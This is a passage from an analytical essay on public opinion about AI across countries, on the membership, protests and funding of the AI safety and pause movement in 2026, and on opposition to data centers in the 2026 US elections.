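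India's low figure is partly due to people without an opinion. In Pew's survey, 19 percent of Indians were mainly concerned, 39 percent were equally concerned and excited, 16 percent were mainly excited, and the remaining 26 percent chose none of these answers. Fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. In the Melbourne sample, by contrast, 87 percent of Indian respondents had a university degree and 64 percent had some training or education in AI. In China, 76 percent had a degree. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. The adjustment helps, but an online panel made up mostly of graduates can't show what villagers who have never used AI would think of it.

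### Growth, culture and technology companies

People in emerging economies may trust AI more because they expect it to make them better off. In Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, Nicole Gillespie attributes their higher trust to the greater relative benefits AI offers and its growing role in economic development. A chatbot that answers medical questions, for example, is more useful to someone who lives hours from a doctor. In her survey, 82 percent of people in emerging economies had experienced or observed benefits from AI, compared with 65 percent in advanced ones.

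This economic explanation concerns gains rather than lost jobs. People in emerging economies trusted AI more even though they were more likely to have experienced or observed job losses due to it (46 percent, compared with 34 percent). Expected growth cannot explain all the differences between countries, since Brazilians were about as concerned as Australians, and South Koreans were much less concerned than either.

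A second explanation is national culture. Individualist societies might see AI as a threat to privacy and personal choice, while collectivist ones might welcome it if it seems to serve the common good. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) make this argument about Germany and China in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*. Their German participants were more cautious than their Chinese ones, but they used a convenience sample of only 52 Germans and 60 Chinese people. They also cite S. Wang's much larger survey of 20 countries, which included measures of national culture and found that age, sex and education were the main predictors of people's views.

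Culture also changes too slowly to explain some recent shifts. The Melbourne team asked people in 17 countries about the same uses of AI in 2022 and 2024. The share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 71 to 44 percent in Brazil and from 72 to 55 percent in India.

People's experience with technology companies could matter too. Americans and Europeans have had years of scandals over privacy and misinformation, and may expect AI companies to behave no better. In emerging economies, 55 percent of people had high confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with 30 percent in advanced economies, one of the largest differences in the study. However, these figures measure confidence rather than experience, and people who like AI will probably think better of the companies that make it.

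### Democracy and acceptance of AI

Several of the countries with the most trust in AI, including China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, have authoritarian governments. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025), a non-peer-reviewed working paper from a Hungarian research institute, examines this pattern by comparing the Melbourne survey's averages for 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10 on elections, civil liberties and other aspects of government.

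More democratic countries accepted AI less, but they also tend to be richer, older and more individualist, and any of these differences could be the real cause. Kiss and Rosa-García therefore used a regression with *control variables*. For acceptance, it looks like this:

average acceptance = a + b × democracy score + c × individualism score + effects of other national characteristics + error

Here b is the expected difference in acceptance between otherwise similar countries one point apart on democracy. If individualism were the real reason democracies are wary, adding it to the equation should shrink b toward zero.

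The other characteristics were the share of women, average age, education, national income per person, and self-reported AI knowledge, skills and training. The table gives b for three outcomes.

| Controls | Acceptance (1 to 5) | Perceived trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.133 | −0.173 | −0.179 |
| Population, income and knowledge of AI | −0.046 | −0.068 | −0.044 (not significant) |
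| The same, plus individualism (42 countries) | −0.067 | −0.058 | −0.065 (not significant) |

With all the controls except individualism, a country five points more democratic than another would score about 0.2 points lower on acceptance. Democracy's link with acceptance and perceived trustworthiness remains after controlling for individualism as well. Its link with trust is no longer statistically significant under the full set of controls, with or without individualism, although according to the paper's abstract the link persists for all three outcomes.

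The fullest equation uses 12 characteristics to explain the averages of only 42 countries, so a few unusual countries could change the result. Some of the controls may also remove part of any effect that democracy has on acceptance. For example, if people who accept AI go on to learn about it, comparing only countries with similar knowledge of AI hides some of the difference in acceptance.

Kiss and Rosa-García got similar results with democracy scores from 2017, which AI can hardly have affected. When they left out China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, democracy's link with acceptance and trustworthiness became somewhat stronger, so the result doesn't depend on a handful of strict autocracies. But a comparison like this can't show that democracy makes people wary, because something else about these countries could affect both.

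If the link is causal, it could work in several ways. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to unexplained decisions from officials may mind them less from machines. Favorable coverage in government-controlled media could also persuade people that AI is good for them. Brauner and colleagues suggest this explanation for a Chinese study in which people who used more media saw more benefits in AI but not fewer risks.

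Censorship could also distort the survey if respondents are reluctant to criticize a technology their government promotes. This would probably affect some questions more than others. For example, a Chinese respondent might hesitate to call the country's AI laws inadequate but feel free to express worry about hacking. Two-thirds of the Chinese sample did express concern about AI's risks, though this was the lowest share of any country. Censorship cannot be the only reason for high trust, because Indians can vote their government out and trusted AI even more than Chinese respondents did.

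### The ecological fallacy

People in a rich country can be more worried about AI on average than people in a poorer one, even if high earners worry less than low earners in both. In a hypothetical rich country, 40 percent of high earners and 60 percent of low earners are worried, while in a hypothetical poorer country the figures are 20 and 40 percent. If each group is half of its country's population, 50 percent of people in the rich country are worried, compared with 30 percent in the poorer one. The higher average in the rich country therefore doesn't show that having more money makes people worry.

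This mistake, drawing a conclusion about individuals from differences between groups, is called the *ecological fallacy*. The two patterns can conflict because a country's politics or newspapers, for example, can raise or lower worry among rich and poor alike.

Individualism may relate to attitudes toward AI differently across countries than among people within one country. Kiss and Rosa-García found that more individualist countries were less accepting of AI in their simpler equations, though this link disappeared when they added all the controls. Among Americans, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that individualists were more supportive of using AI. The first study measured individualism as personal autonomy against loyalty to a group, and the second mainly as dislike of government interference. Even so, we should not use a country's individualism to predict how individualists there will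 feel about AI.

In many of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, people who have heard a lot about AI are more likely than others to be mainly excited about it. But the share of people who are mainly excited is no higher in countries where more people have heard a lot about AI. The correlation across countries, calculated from Pew's figures, is about −0.1, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Combining countries into one sample can cause a similar problem. In the Melbourne survey, 69 percent of people who placed themselves in a high-income group trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of those in a low-income group. Only 54 percent of the high-income group thought AI regulation was necessary, compared with more than 70 percent of everyone else. Yet Lundgren and Tallberg, who compared people within the same country, found that high earners supported regulation more. The results may conflict because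 the Melbourne figures pool all 47 countries. Only 48 percent of Indian respondents thought regulation was necessary, which would lower the high-income group's figure if unusually many of them called themselves well-off, as in Lundgren and Tallberg's Indian panel.

### Patterns within and between countries

Education predicts concern about AI better within countries than between them. In about half of Pew's countries, less educated people were more likely to be mainly concerned, but people in rich countries, who are more educated on average, were no less concerned than people in poorer ones. Older people were also more concerned in most countries. In Greece, 59 percent of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18 percent of those under 35. The American gap was only 7 points and has since almost closed. People in Japan were less concerned than those in most countries,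 despite Japan having one of the world's oldest populations.

Concern about AI is related to trust in government, both within countries and between them. In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than those who were mainly concerned to trust their own country to regulate it. Concern also tended to be lower in countries where more people had this trust. The correlation is about −0.5 across all 25 countries, or −0.4 without India, which had by far the most trust. Greece had the least, at 22 percent, and was among the most concerned.

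This doesn't show that trusting regulators makes people less worried about AI, since people who like AI may expect it to be easy to control. Party loyalty also affects trust. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more trusting. In the United States, 54 percent of Republicans trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. This is a problem for safety advocates, because the people most worried about AI are often those who least trust the governments that would have to restrain it.

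People are more afraid of AI in a job when they think the job requires qualities that AI cannot have. For example, someone who believes that a judge needs compassion, and that no machine can have it, will tend to be more afraid of an AI judge. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, which surveyed 500 people in each country about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. As they had predicted, the same mismatch also explained differences between countries. They avoided the ecological fallacy by measuring the reason for the fear in individuals before using it to explain national differences. Nobody has yet tested the link between democracy and acceptance in this way, by measuring whether people who are used to unexplained official decisions mind them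 less from AI.

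## Who joins, who protests and who pays

Far more people tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast than have ever joined a campaign to slow it down. The biggest AI safety marches of 2026 drew a few hundred people each. A group this small may differ from the worried public in its members' jobs, incomes and values, so it needs to be studied separately.

The best data are on alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, and effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. These two communities have supplied much of the movement's staff, money and ideas. We know much less about the members of campaign groups and the people who march with them.

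### Researchers and effective altruists

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that most were under 30. About 55 percent called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and only four people called themselves conservative. Most were men, 84 percent according to a heading in the write-up and about nine in ten according to its text.

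The survey also measured three moral values. Alignment researchers generally valued compassion highly and tradition little. They varied more on liberty, though most were near the middle. They scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions. Berg and colleagues think this may be part of what draws them to AI safety.

Roughly two-thirds of the researchers supported pausing or slowing AI development. In an online discussion of the results, Berg said the team had trained a classifier to predict views on a pause from the researchers' personality and values. The liberty score was the most useful predictor. This resembles O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' finding that individualism helped to predict the public's views on regulating AI. But it does not tell us whether researchers who valued liberty highly were more or less likely to support a pause. With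 about 125 people and many possible predictors, a different one could easily come first in a new sample.

AE Studio surveyed effective altruists and alignment researchers at the same time, and *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a combined total of about 375 respondents. The effective altruism movement's own surveys are much larger. *EA Survey 2022* had 3,567 respondents, about 80 percent of whom were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents and left out the question about religion to save space.

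| | Effective altruists | Alignment researchers | Polls of the US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 69% men, 26% women | 84 to 90% men | Women are more worried about AI |
| Age | Median of 31 | Most under 30 | Young adults are about as negative as older people, or more so |
| Race | 75% white | – | Little evidence |
| Education | About 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the top 25 | – | People with degrees expect less harm but want more regulation |
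| Politics | 70% left, 5% right | About 55% progressive, four conservatives | Democrats are more negative, but most people in both parties prefer mandatory standards |
| Religion | 80% non-religious (2022) | – | No clear link with concern |

Both communities differ in makeup from the wider group of people who are worried about AI. If men and women are equal in number, Quinnipiac's figures imply that women make up about 58 percent of very concerned people, but they were at most 16 percent of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed.

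The political imbalance is even larger. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, Republicans were almost as likely as Democrats to prefer mandatory standards to no regulation. If the parties were the same size, Republicans would make up 48 percent of the partisans who wanted standards. Yet only 5 percent of effective altruists lean right. The cultural explanation predicts that supporters will lean left, but such a small difference in opinion can't produce such a lopsided community. The universities, technical careers and friendships that lead people into this community probably matter more.

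Both surveys relied on volunteers. AE Studio recruited almost all its researchers through a post on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI. The team behind the effective altruism survey suspects that less committed people are less likely to answer. Effective altruists also support other causes, such as animal welfare, so their profile doesn't exactly match that of AI safety supporters. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* describes how about 1,850 respondents to the 2024 survey ranked these causes.

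### PauseAI's members

In a mid-2026 fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes claim that PauseAI has groups in more than 15 countries, thousands of supporters and volunteers, and about 200 applications to volunteer each month. Fournes runs the international organization, which is separate from PauseAI US. The French group, which they call the first to support itself, has more than 100 paying members. Applying to volunteer is free, so the French figure is a better guide to how many people are firmly committed.

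These numbers don't show who the members are, but a few have described themselves in the appeal or in the discussion below it. Fournes left a ten-year career in deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, and worked for PauseAI for two years without pay. One director of PauseAI Australia is a maths teacher, and a volunteer there works in IT automation. The appeal also mentions volunteers in law and risk management. These are educated people in secure-sounding jobs, much like Parkin's nuclear disarmers, except that several come from the technology industry. However, people who write long posts about their activism are unlikely to be typical members.

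Their motives are more varied than PauseAI's official message. The maths teacher estimated that about half of those who join the Australian group are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The group still puts extinction first when talking to politicians and journalists.

### The protests of 2026

The London march in February brought PauseAI together with Pull the Plug, which wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. A former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion had set up the group a few months earlier. *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes marchers with very different concerns. Three picture-book authors and illustrators feared that AI would copy and replace their work. Others talked about the environment, the power of technology companies or AI's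 effect on people's ability to think. A man with a master's degree in computational intelligence was worried about extinction. Few of the people the reporter asked had followed that week's dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, which suggests that the organizers had reached beyond people who follow AI news closely.

The San Francisco march in March had a narrower appeal. Its organizer, Stop the AI Race, asked the head of every major AI company to commit to pausing if all the others did. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the crowd as "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white." A speaker at the march wrote in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* that most marchers seemed to think AI was quite likely to kill everyone. Many people with that view had stayed away from earlier protests. The speaker thought virtually everyone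 had come because they knew someone else who was going, despite the work people had put into handing out flyers.

A second San Francisco march, on July 11, drew a more mixed crowd. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that AI workers and students took part, and that marchers complained about rents, job cuts and environmental harm as well as existential risk. Later protests in the city were small. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people gathered outside a technology conference in September. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that about the same number gathered outside OpenAI's office in October, during a walkout in 50 US cities.

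| Protest in 2026 | Reported size | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| London, February | 300 at its peak | Transformer |
| | 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards | Pull the Plug, an organizer |
| San Francisco, March | Nearly 200 | Michaël Trazzi, the organizer |
| | About 150 | A speaker |
| San Francisco, Saturday, July 11 | About 400 | Financial Express |
| San Francisco, Thursday, September 17 | About two dozen | Torrez |
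| San Francisco, Tuesday, October 20 | About two dozen | KQED |

The two smallest protests took place on weekdays. Students and people with flexible jobs can attend on a Thursday morning more easily than warehouse workers can, so timing alone could affect how many people come and what jobs they have.

The speaker's remark about personal connections agrees with older research on protest. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. All the applicants already believed in the cause. Those who went were more likely than those who withdrew to have friends among the participants and experience of organizing, while the two groups differed much less in how strongly they believed.

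If AI campaigns recruit in the same way, a crowd of mostly white men may reflect whom the first organizers knew. It would be weak evidence of which groups most want a pause. A woman who is terrified of AI but knows nobody in the movement would stay at home, while a man with milder worries would go because his roommate was going. Neither economic position nor cultural values would explain this difference, though both might affect who their friends are.

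### What a crowd survey would settle

Nobody appears to have published a survey of the crowd at an AI protest, so descriptions of these marches rely on what reporters and participants noticed. A reporter can see roughly how many marchers are women but not how many fear for their jobs. The people quoted in interviews may also be unrepresentative. The three protesters Yeni Şafak quoted from a later Pause AI UK march were aged 24, 33 and 60, and all talked about extinction. They may have been typical, or the reporter may have chosen them because extinction makes a better story.

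Scientific American's *U.S. Protesters Increasingly Reject Political Violence, ‘No Kings’ Survey Finds* reports that Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, and her team used tablets and QR codes to survey 348 people at a Washington march against President Trump. Researchers at such events usually spread out through the crowd and approach people at fixed intervals, such as every fifth person, to avoid choosing only those who look friendly.

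Some marchers will refuse a survey or give up halfway. To help address this, researchers can combine short interviews with longer questionnaires that people mail back. Researchers studying Extinction Rebellion's 2019 protests in London collected 303 interviews and 232 questionnaires. Comparing the two groups lets researchers check whether people who return the questionnaire are older or more committed than the rest.

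AI protests are small, which would make them easier to survey. When a sample is a large part of a crowd, the usual margin of error shrinks:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

Here N is the size of the crowd, and the other letters mean the same as in the formula for polls. Interviewing 150 people in a crowd of 300 would give a margin of about 6 points. Fisher's 348 interviews, in a crowd of perhaps more than 200,000, gave a margin of about 5 points. So a few volunteers could describe an AI march about as precisely as a professional team described a huge one, provided few people refused.

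The survey should ask marchers about their occupation, whether they expect AI to harm their own work, why they came, whom they came with, and whether they agree with some of Kahan's statements about equality. It should repeat questions from a national poll so that researchers can compare marchers with members of the public who also want a pause. If marchers were much more egalitarian than those people but no more likely to fear for their jobs, that would support the cultural explanation. If the main difference were that marchers knew other marchers, neither economic position nor cultural values would explain much about who protests.

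McAdam's method, which compares participants with people who signed up but didn't come, would be better still. Organizers who take sign-ups online have a list of those people. Even then, the results from one march would apply only to that march. Forty percent of marchers at a No Kings protest in Philadelphia told Fisher's team that Americans might have to use violence to save the country, compared with 23 percent in Washington a few months later. Opinion may have changed, or the two cities may have attracted different people.

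### Who pays

PauseAI is poor. Da Rui and Fournes say it has spent less than $600,000 since it began in 2023, or about $200,000 a year, and that its money would run out in October 2026. They wanted $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to carry out their plans and about $3.5 million to expand faster. These figures come from the organization's own appeal for donations, which gives its writers a reason to stress how much they have done with little money.

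The wider field depends heavily on a few people who got rich in technology. Its largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is another major donor. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a very large gift to the Future of Life Institute. Much of the field's money pays for research and policy work. Da Rui and Fournes say that even the budget they hope for would be a tiny fraction of the field's spending.

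Effective altruists also give as individuals. In the 2024 survey, 15 percent said that their main career strategy was "earning to give," or taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. A researcher who found high earners among donors to AI safety might conclude that wealth frees people to worry about the distant future, when some of those donors took high-paying jobs because they already wanted to donate. There may not be many such people, though. In earlier surveys, effective altruists' incomes and donations were surprisingly low, probably because many respondents were students or had just started work.

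The economic explanation implies that people with large technology fortunes should oppose restraint, and many do. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million to support AI-friendly politicians. That is at least 125 times what PauseAI had ever spent. Self-interest therefore describes the movement's opponents better than its donors, who are few enough for their personal convictions to decide where the money goes.

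The sources of money may also limit what campaigners ask for. In the discussion below PauseAI's appeal, one prospective donor was looking for causes that would not soon be "inundated with Anthropic money." Employees of a successful AI company can become rich enough to fund the field, and if they do, the field's budget will grow with the profits of a company that campaigners may want to restrain. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, raised a related concern about the movement's history. He said if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, we might suspect that something was going wrong.

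### Conscience constituents, threatened workers or both

Everyone has a stake in preventing extinction, but whether the people who act also have an unusual material stake in restraining AI varies by group.

The illustrators in London were defending their trade. One of them told Transformer that AI was "scraping our work and regurgitating it and replacing us." One of her friends talked about the "crushing of creativity" and its effect on humanity. However, the illustrators would gain little from PauseAI's treaty, which would not affect most of today's image generators. They may have wanted to protect their income, object to what AI companies had done, or both. A survey that recorded only their occupation would count them as threatened workers.

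Effective altruists fit the idea of a conscience constituent better. In the 2024 survey, about 46 percent were vegan or vegetarian, which suggests that many are used to giving things up for others' benefit. Most AI safety donors and volunteers would have more money or free time if they left the movement. But some people at its center have a stake in it, because they work for research institutes and advocacy groups that expand when concern about AI grows. Parkin's critics made a similar point about public-service professionals. The researcher Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, has observed that outsiders can't easily tell sincere concern from a desire for power when both would lead to the same behavior.

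AI company employees have the most obvious reason to oppose restraint, since their salaries depend on the industry's growth and many own shares. Yet AI workers joined the July march, and in the same month employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier." This is hard to explain as simple self-interest, but somewhat easier if the demand is a pause that applies to every company, as at the San Francisco marches, because then no employee's firm would fall behind its rivals. Signing a letter is also a smaller sacrifice than resigning. Da Rui and Fournes regard researchers who leave AI companies over safety as an important signal, and these researchers give up income.

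An engineer who watches an AI system learn to do her job also has a better idea than most people of how fast the technology is improving. She might want a slowdown because she fears for her career, fears for everyone, or thinks her managers are risking other people's lives. Researchers could ask employees about their motives, but the answers would be hard to check, because few would want to admit that they were mainly worried about their own jobs.

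PauseAI expects to grow by appealing more to self-interest. Da Rui and Fournes worry that the public sees AI safety as an "ally movement," in which people act for others such as future generations. They think movements do better when members are defending themselves. One of their recent campaigns, with the slogan "AI is not just coming for your job," uses fear of unemployment to start conversations about extinction. In France, the campaign held demonstrations in three cities and collected more than 70 personal testimonies.

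### The dispute over a broader base

Some people in the field don't want a mass movement. Much AI safety work has been what campaigners call an inside game, in which experts brief officials, help draft laws or take safety jobs inside AI companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* gives this approach some of the credit for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. But these gains were fragile. Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its law.

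Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks a badly run popular movement could damage AI safety's greatest strengths, which he believes are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. He also expects a broad coalition to lose sight of catastrophic risk, because the demands that attract crowds, such as child safety laws or a halt to data centers, do not necessarily reduce it. Polls give this worry some basis, since fewer people fear extinction than fear job losses or hacking. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, similarly fears that people who understand the problem poorly would overwhelm the experts.

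Supporters of a broader movement think the experts lack power. Alex McCoy, who works for the political group Humans First, argues that Congress will pass laws on AI in any case and that organized groups will decide what the laws say. Da Rui and Fournes give an example from Brussels, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. A politician who hears from an expert once and from industry every week has little reason to take risks for the expert. Da Rui and Fournes argue that letters from hundreds of voters, even clumsy ones, would change that.

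Their own appeal includes a counterexample, which is that governments agreed to restrict human cloning without strong public pressure. They reply that companies and governments have far more to gain from AI than from cloning, so a pause would need more support from voters. This is plausible, but it also means that campaigners face much stronger opposition than the opponents of cloning did, and public support for a pause may not be firm enough to overcome it.

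McCoy also wants campaigns to center the people most affected, because they "are going to fight the hardest." Transformer lists some of them, including graduates who can't find work, women humiliated with fake sexual images, and content moderators in Nairobi. This strategy builds on the economic explanation but also includes victims of abuse. McCarthy and Zald would have predicted difficulties. A movement that wants unemployed graduates or badly paid moderators to organize will probably have to pay for their travel and staff, and PauseAI can hardly pay for its own.

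Readers of PauseAI's appeal also discussed the objection that companies might take control of whatever regulation a movement wins. They mentioned the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created in 1887 to regulate railroads and which critics later accused of serving them. One reader replied that the same could happen to rules that experts negotiate quietly. Another thought private negotiations might be easier to protect from company control. If both are partly right, the objection concerns how to design the rules and gives little reason to keep the public out.

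Both sides also worry about violence. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. Leicht had warned that a popular strategy would link serious organizations with extremists in the public's mind. Transformer argues the opposite, that angry people are more dangerous when they have no lawful movement to join. We can't judge from a single attack which is right, because it doesn't show whether organized campaigning has encouraged more people to turn violent than it has held back.

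Turnout doesn't settle the argument either. London's broad coalition attracted more people than the narrower San Francisco march a few weeks later, but San Francisco's July march drew about 400. The October walkout had the kind of base that McCoy recommends. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions created its organizer, Irreplaceable, yet only about two dozen people came to its San Francisco rally. Turnout may have been low because the walkout was on a Tuesday and split among 50 simultaneous protests. Still, having leaders from many movements doesn't guarantee that their followers will come.

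Some campaigners hope to recruit people with varied concerns without adding to their demands. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says the group welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they accept its proposed solution. The international PauseAI requires its national groups to follow a charter and can stop them using its name if they break the charter. If people who join because they are worried about their jobs go on to write to politicians about extinction, the movement can grow without changing its message, but if most of them leave or want to talk about unemployment instead, Leicht's worry is justified. PauseAI is setting up a database of its contacts with supporters, which could show how many people who joined through the jobs campaign are still active a year later.

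## Allied campaigns, data centers and the 2026 US elections

People who want a broader AI safety movement hope to recruit those who already want limits on AI for other reasons. How much these allies would help depends on how far their demands overlap with those of safety advocates. Data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI, are the best test case because Americans answered polls about them, organized against them and voted on them in 2026.

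### Campaigns with reasons of their own

Some of these campaigns aim to protect people's livelihoods, and people can support their demands whether or not they think AI might escape human control. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, wanted California to require a trained human in every heavy self-driving truck, to save jobs and protect other people on the road. The legislature passed such a bill in 2023, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days that year, partly over AI. Their new contract does not count AI as a writer and bars studios from making writers use it. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees, so the dispute was about credit, pay and who decides whether to use AI. Actors also went on strike and won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves.

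Parents have campaigned over AI products already on sale. Megan Garcia of Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself, arguing that its product was dangerous to children. In September 2025, she and other parents asked senators for safeguards. A parent might well say that a company had lost control of its chatbot when it harmed a teenager, but safety advocates use "loss of control" to mean a much larger danger.

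The Catholic Church has come closer to sharing the advocates' fear. Pope Francis asked governments for a binding treaty on AI in his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, mainly to protect human dignity and peace. In a January 2025 document, the Vatican took seriously the warning that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's survival, though that warning concerns one military use of AI.

Some people on the populist right share the fear of losing control of AI. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed the 2025 superintelligence statement, which warns of it. Others stress more familiar complaints. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who once managed a Republican senator's campaign and now runs the Alliance for Secure AI. He thinks data centers represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI, rising energy prices and "corruption"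 from "Big Tech oligarchs."

The left has a similar complaint about concentrated wealth. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that House progressives introduced a resolution on October 29, 2026, against bailing out AI companies if the investment boom collapsed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Greg Casar, who chairs the progressives' caucus, as wanting to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires." Casar sees the people who own AI as the threat, whereas safety advocates also worry about systems that even their owners don't control.

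A government could grant nearly all these demands and still leave companies free to build more powerful systems. The groups have more in common when they are defending something, such as states' power to regulate AI. A federal law that removed that power could block a union's truck bill, a parents' chatbot bill and a safety group's testing bill at once.

### Rising opposition to data centers

The share of Americans who opposed the construction of new data centers in their area rose from 49 percent in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, which ended in March 2026, to 61 percent in its summer survey, in June and July. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) calls this the largest shift on any AI question in the two surveys. Support fell from 21 to 14 percent, and 44 percent of people were strongly opposed.

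Over the same four months, general views of AI hardly changed. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a statistically insignificant change. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68 percent. If growing fear of AI had turned people against data centers, these figures should have risen too. More likely causes include new data center projects, higher electricity bills and news about both.

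Annenberg's comparison of people who use AI with people who don't supports this reading.

| Use of AI in the past month | Expect AI's impact on the US to be negative | Oppose new data centers in their area |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 54% | 64% |
| A few times | 40% | 60% |
| Many times or almost every day | 29% | 60% |

Frequent AI users were much less negative about AI than people who never used it, but they were almost as likely to oppose a nearby data center.

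In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 65 percent opposed data centers in their communities, according to its researchers in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Asked to explain their views in their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned environmental damage, 15 percent effects on their quality of life, 10 percent higher utility bills and 13 percent distrust of AI or the industry. Together, the first three reasons were mentioned about four times as often as distrust. Local critics in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* similarly complained about noise, property values, water and energy.

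The 13 percent are the most promising recruits for safety advocates. One of them wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment," which is close to PauseAI's position. The true share with such worries may be higher, because people tend to answer open questions with the first reason that comes to mind, which is more likely to be a dry well than uncontrollable AI.

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for banning a local data center fell by 19 points when the alternative included safeguards on AI. Those safeguards would not reduce the data center's noise or water use, so at least some of the fall probably reflects concern about AI itself, though that concern may be about jobs.

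CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports a connection between voters' views of data centers and their views of AI. This is compatible with Annenberg's results, because people who dislike AI can be somewhat more opposed to data centers at any given time even if a rise in opposition over four months has nothing to do with AI.

### Who opposes them

Self-interest should explain opposition to data centers especially well, because an electricity bill is about as clear a stake as a tax bill, and people who live beside a building site don't have to guess how it will affect them.

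But material interest only partly explains the pattern of opposition. In Annenberg's summer survey, 70 percent of adults under 30 were opposed, compared with 57 percent of those aged 65 and over. If property values were the main reason, we would expect more opposition among older people, who are more likely to own their homes. Annenberg also asked everyone about "their area," and most respondents presumably had no project planned nearby, so their stake was hypothetical.

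The cultural explanation fits the party differences somewhat better. In Annenberg's survey, 69 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans opposed data centers, and in the August survey the figures were 76 and 52 percent. Data centers have much in common with the nuclear plants Wildavsky wrote about, but his theory doesn't predict that most Republicans would oppose them too.

Republicans were also not simply following Trump, who said that towns that refused data centers would be "backwards and poor," according to Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026). Other Republican leaders were less consistent. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the center of AI development, then announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centers. Republicans were therefore hearing conflicting cues from within their party,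 which in Zaller's account should weaken the influence of party loyalty.

### Local groups and ballot measures

Campaigners against data centers have large numbers of people willing to act, which AI safety groups lack. According to a tracking website cited by Mother Jones, at least 268 local groups in 37 states are organizing more than 300,000 people against data centers. That count probably includes people who once signed a petition as well as committed organizers. Even so, a hundredth of that number would be far more people than attend PauseAI's protests. The news outlet Heatmap estimated that companies or local governments had canceled projects worth more than $260 billion in 2026.

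The local groups bring together people who rarely campaign on the same side. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) lists environmentalists, people struggling with electricity costs, supporters of local control and farmers worried about losing land. Each could be satisfied by a different concession, such as a lower electricity rate for the town or a site away from good farmland, and none of these would make an AI system safer.

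In November 2026, according to Trish, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and 40 of the results restricted construction. The average margin was 49 percentage points, or roughly 74 percent to 25. Both Edgewater, a strongly Republican city in Florida, and Alhambra, a strongly Democratic one in California, voted for a ban. (Bloomberg counted 43 cities that voted for restrictions.)

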